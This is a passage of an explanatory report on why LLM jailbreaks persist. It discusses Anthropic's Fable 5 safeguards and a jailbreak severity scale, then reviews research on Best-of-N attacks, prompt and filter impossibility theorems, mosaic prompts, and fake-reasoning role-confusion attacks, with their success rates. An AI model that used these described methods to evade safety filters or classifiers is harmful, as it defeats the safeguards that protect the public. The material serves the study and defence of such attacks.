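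Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement does not report whether the classifier had become easier to jailbreak. The 85% figure therefore measures the gain for users without showing whether the change weakened security.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Both the coding and biology classifiers have what Anthropic calls a *safety margin*, a range of requests that they block although the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic uses this margin to divide jailbreaks into three kinds:

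- A *minor* jailbreak gets an answer to something inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request, but not to the clearly harmful requests that the classifiers exist to block.
- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets the model to do one particular harmful thing.
- A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, to be minor. But the boundaries are hard to apply to repairing code. In a longer account of its hacking safeguards, Anthropic classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and finding flaws they would miss as high-risk. The same request to fix a program could belong to any of these categories, depending on the program's flaws. A classifier that reads only the request may be unable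 to categorize it until the model has found the flaw.

Much of the dispute over public jailbreak claims is also about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny reported using several AI agents together to get useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards.

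The public evidence does not settle how serious Pliny's June results were. A universal jailbreak would have to work across a whole area, and screenshots of separate answers can't show that one method does. The launch classifiers also did not cover psychological manipulation. The system prompt has little bearing on the question, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

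The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. If the first criterion, capability gain, scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

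The Amazon finding would score roughly as follows, if Anthropic's test results are right:

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
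| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Intermediate, because the request was simple but the scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | High, because the request was an ordinary one and soon became public |

The zero in the first row makes the finding CJS-0, whatever the other scores are. If a reviewer thought the same request could reveal flaws that only Fable 5 can find, the first score would be above zero, the other scores would count, and the high discoverability score would raise the level. The scale therefore doesn't resolve the June dispute, but it shows that trying the same request on difficult code and comparing Fable 5's results with those of weaker models could have resolved it.

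Starting with capability gain is reasonable, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds little danger. It also makes Anthropic's main argument from June decisive, and it makes the severity score depend on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it now scores zero, because every scanner can detect it. A jailbreak also becomes less severe whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the total danger has grown.

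In June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had proposed different criteria for judging a jailbreak: how many requests it works on, whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before the government chose a response. This would have produced the missing comparison without relying on Anthropic.

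Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about independence, since companies that score jailbreaks of their own models benefit from low scores. It also warns against relying on a single number, citing twenty years of experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an affected computer is used for. A jailbreak score could have the same weakness, because a jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

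Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It doesn't pay for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the channel unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The channel doesn't cover jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons.

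No other developer or government appears to have adopted the severity scale, and Anthropic still describes it as an early draft.

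## Why training alone has not been enough: the explanations compared

Researchers give different reasons why no developer has built a model that nobody can jailbreak. Two of these, competing objectives and shallow alignment, are faults in how developers train models today, so better training might correct them. Other explanations suggest that training alone could never be enough.

### Many attempts at a small chance

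Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 100,000. A model that refuses 99.9% of jailbreak prompts therefore does very well in a test that sends each prompt once, but offers little protection against someone who can automate the attempts.

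Training can lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it can't give a model a record of earlier attempts when each one starts a new conversation. The thousandth attempt is therefore as likely to work as the first. A company that hosts the model can monitor accounts and close one that has received 1,000 refusals, but this safeguard is separate from training.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated attempts at a harmful request succeed. Their program made small random changes to the letters of a request, such as their capitalisation, and sent new versions until one got a harmful answer. They used 159 requests and up to 10,000 versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 versions and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered half of the requests within 100 versions,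 which cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. Circuit breakers helped, but Llama 3 with this defence still answered 52% of the requests.

The success rate rose with the number of attempts roughly according to

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for each model. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result of up to 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points.

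If attempts were independent and all had the same chance of success, the curve would rise faster, with nearly all the requests succeeding soon after the first ones. The actual rise is slower partly because some requests are much harder than others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, and notes that averaging over unequal chances is a well-known source of such curves. When chances are unequal, a calculation based on their average overestimates how many requests will succeed. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half 0.01%. The average chance is about 5%, which would mean that 99% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because nearly all the easy requests succeed but only 1% of the hard ones do.

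The wording matters too, since sending 500 different versions of a request was much more effective than sending the same one 500 times. A changed prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, so most of the successes were partly luck. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) states that a success rate for many attempts means something only if the attempts really differ, which requires randomness in the prompts, the model or its defences. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard on one model were usually hard on the others, so switching models may not help much either.

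Attempts also take effort because someone has to find the harmful answer among thousands of refusals. Hughes and colleagues used an automatic judge, but it made mistakes, so they checked every answer it flagged. An attacker without scientific training could not do this for a chemical recipe. Success also usually produces one harmful answer rather than a universal jailbreak. These obstacles are smallest with open-weight models, because nobody can close the attacker's account and each attempt requires only computing time.

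The arithmetic explains why a small failure rate matters, but not why training leaves one.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that some prompt will always bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

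P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s then changes the weights, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The attacker needs a prompt that the bad source would be likely to write and the good source would not. Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the last ratio by e^β on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

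(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. "Almost" means within ε on a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good.

For example, let α be one in 500 million, β be 5 and ε be 0.1. These values of α and β are within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The formula gives (20.0 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. If more training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only one or two more sentences.

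Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on a safety-trained version of Llama 2. They trained a copy of the model to behave disagreeably, then used text from that copy as a prompt for the original. The original started to behave disagreeably after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In a similar comparison, β was five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the pre-trained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

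The proof requires that the bad source keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that it remain distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. These are strong assumptions, and nobody has shown that real models are mixtures of this kind. The assumptions might not hold for a model trained to become more cautious as hostile text accumulates. Wolf and colleagues also show that a conversation is harder to exploit than a single prompt, because each refusal becomes part of the text and strengthens the good source.

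The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. If the aim is politeness, one rude sentence is a failure, but a weapon-maker needs a long and accurate answer. The prompt in the proof consists of text that the bad source would write. Such text is easy to produce for rudeness, but for a chemical weapon it might have to contain much of the information the attacker wants. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt that making bad behaviour rarer will be enough, but it doesn't show that a prompt of a few sentences can elicit every dangerous answer.

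### A theorem about filters

Filters are the usual alternative to relying on training, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can use a shortcut, but everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the many small choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request,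 but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result assumes that such puzzles are secure and that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would need safeguards itself. But they designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any company's model behaves this way. They accept that their model may seem contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. A flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain had once looked purely theoretical, but in 2016 thieves used it to steal more than $60 million.

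Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer. They point out that if harmful answers were easy to recognise, a filter for them would be trivial to build.

These results are about filters, so they don't explain why training fails. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement has to be part of the model, which is an argument for better training. The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so they don't directly cover the probes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use. In practice, the results support Wei and colleagues' advice to make safeguards as capable as the model they protect.

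### A purpose that the prompt does not reveal

Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to find software flaws by asking it to repair them. A program's owner and someone who wants to break into it could send that request in the same words. Training cannot teach a model to help the owner and refuse the attacker if their requests differ only in what the sender plans to do.

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. Many ordinary programs contain the same functions, so a user could ask for each one in a separate conversation and then combine them. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests *mosaic prompts*. Each answer would be acceptable by itself, so even a perfect judge of single answers would allow them all.

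Glukhov and colleagues add two arguments from theory. The first uses Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. A filter therefore can't recognise every malicious program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. An imperfect filter can also be useful, just as antivirus software is useful although it misses some viruses.

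The second argument concerns filters that check only answers. Suppose a filter allows a harmless text A and blocks a harmful text B. The user may have told the model to write in a code in which A stands for B. Because the filter checks only the answer, it can't rule this out for any pair of texts. To block every possible disguise, it would have to block everything. One reply is that a filter can also check the prompt, which often contains the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this. Glukhov and colleagues answer that a user could describe the code as a complicated program whose effect is clear only once someone runs it.

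An attacker who divides up a task must know how the parts fit together, which limits the danger from beginners. But Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the model might sometimes supply a plan for dividing the task too. They recommend methods that computer security uses for problems without a complete solution, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Identity checks like OpenAI's supply information that a single prompt lacks.

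Hidden intent is the clearest reason why training needs help from other safeguards, but it explains little about jailbreaks in which the harmful purpose is obvious. When a request for a bomb recipe is followed by a gibberish suffix, the intent is still plain, so a model that answers it has failed for another reason.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes one such reason. Companies divide the text a model receives into roles: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the results of tools such as web searches, and the model's own reasoning. Special markers label each role, and each role carries a different level of authority. For example, a model should act on its own reasoning but should never obey instructions in a web page. Ye and colleagues argue that models recognise these roles mainly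 by how the text sounds.

To test this, they had another language model write fake reasoning, in the target model's style, in favour of answering a harmful request. They then added it to the user's message. The six OpenAI models they tested answered 0% to 4% of the harmful requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, three of them answered more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models answered between 17% and 52%. Absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so compliance evidently depended little on the quality of the argument. Style mattered far more, as rewording the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

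Ye and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. They placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for each role and trained a linear probe to identify the role. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text, so style alone had put the model into nearly the same state as the correct marker.

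The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Of the attempts whose text scored least like reasoning, 9% succeeded, compared with 90% of those that scored most like it. In 1,000 prompt injection attempts to make an assistant send a private file to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command scored more like a user's words.

This account also fits the failure of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which attackers usually got past by imitating the company running the system.

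Ye and colleagues accept that training on known attacks partly works, since leading models usually catch older ones. But they think that if a model can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation, further training to distrust the imitation will also make it distrust its own reasoning.

Ye and colleagues used probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their explanation covers attacks that imitate a trusted role, but not persuasive stories that users tell in their own role. The weakness may also be fixable, but they leave open whether different training or a different design could separate the roles properly.

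### Tests that hide the size of the problem

In February 2025, Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. independently concluded that progress is slow partly because nobody can measure it well. Chatbot researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts and no objectively correct answer to compare a model's response with, and their automatic attacks are weak.

Schwinn and colleagues add that tests of harmfulness mix different kinds of failure. Some count copying copyrighted text, which not every developer trains its models to avoid, so a poor score may reflect a company's policy rather than a weakness in its model. Companies also change their models without notice. Rando and colleagues point out that developers often block a new attack soon after someone reports it, so other researchers can't repeat the result.

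Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying smaller problems with definite answers. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. They would know that a successful input exists and, without needing another model to judge, could check whether an attack had found the key. This would help them build better attack programs, which would make later tests of defences more informative.

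Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such exercises can miss real weaknesses. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models of the time, which the automatic attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues also expected the cost of testing language models to discourage independent retests like those of the image defences, but eight months later Nasr and colleagues published their retest of 12 defences.

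Rando and colleagues also argue that a rule such as "never give bomb instructions" is hard to define and test, because the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a chatbot should refuse to give bomb instructions to anyone, whereas an image classifier must reject a false cat but still recognise a real one. Schwinn and colleagues do see one advantage for chatbots, because a safeguard classifier can examine the meaning of their inputs and outputs, while detectors for altered pictures had to look for faint changes.

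Bad measurement explains why researchers trusted weak defences and built on them, but it can't be the main reason models are vulnerable. Image classifiers are still vulnerable, although researchers can measure their robustness well.

### The case for more training

The argument that training can succeed is strongest when the problem is a fault in the model. Better training could make refusals less shallow or separate a model's roles more clearly. Activation consistency training almost completely stopped a trained attacker on three of five models, which is evidence that large improvements are possible.

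More adversarial training also helps with images. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 project that trained a billion-parameter image classifier on about five billion examples. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 steps, the classifier labelled 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly, over 10 percentage points better than earlier work. Resisting this one precisely defined kind of change took an enormous amount of training.

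Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI think the need for such a definition is the more basic problem. A developer can usually judge whether a particular prompt is an attempt to break the rules, but can't search through all the prompts that might be. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, and attackers find others. Pre-training larger models has not solved this either. In one study they cite, larger models without special training were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so.

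### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues proposed instead letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any of the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything to make them answer 42. In another, they had to answer questions from a web page on which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. In many such tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improves a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training often makes them worse.

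For harmful requests, however, longer reasoning did not reliably stop the attacks. An attacking language model kept finding wordings for which an answer did not clearly break OpenAI's rules, and even human reviewers often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compare the defending model to a judge, who can use more time to apply the law correctly but not to settle what the law should have said.

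They list four requirements for a safe model: it must be able to separate the parts of its input, its developer must have written suitable rules, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with applying the rules but don't address the other three requirements. Ye and colleagues later found that models lacked the ability to separate the parts of their input, and fake reasoning worked even on GPT-5, a later reasoning model from the same company.

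Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. They forced each model to stop reasoning after a fixed number of tokens or to continue until it reached that number. The table gives approximate results for some of the models:

| What the researchers measured | Model | 100 tokens of reasoning | 16,000 tokens of reasoning |
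|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keeps a secret from its instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refuses harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Keeps planted instructions out of its reasoning as well | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | below 20% |

Longer reasoning again helped with prompt injection, where the researchers had told the models exactly what to ignore, but barely helped with harmful requests. The last row shows that longer reasoning can be dangerous when outsiders can read it, because each extra token is another chance for the model to write something harmful or secret, even if the final answer is safe. If that chance is at least p for every token, the probability that it happens somewhere in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. Companies can hide the reasoning of models they host,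 but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that longer reasoning can add to the robustness a model gains from training but can't replace it. The paper proposes that longer reasoning helps more when an attack resembles what the model saw in training. Adversarial training makes more attacks familiar in this way, so a model that is already fairly robust gains most from extra reasoning time.

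### Better engineering around the model

Another reply, described by Rando and colleagues, is that training need not be perfect because several imperfect safeguards together may make failure rare enough. They accept that such systems have clearly protected users. These safeguards also address some of the proposed reasons why training fails. Monitoring can limit repeated attempts, and identity checks can supply some of the context missing from a prompt. But relying on them means accepting that training alone is not enough, and they offer little for open-weight models.

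Rando and colleagues worry that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Such systems also make it hard to tell how much training has improved. Schwinn and colleagues note, for example, that nobody outside the companies knows whether the models that stopped responding to the suffixes of 2023 had themselves become more robust.
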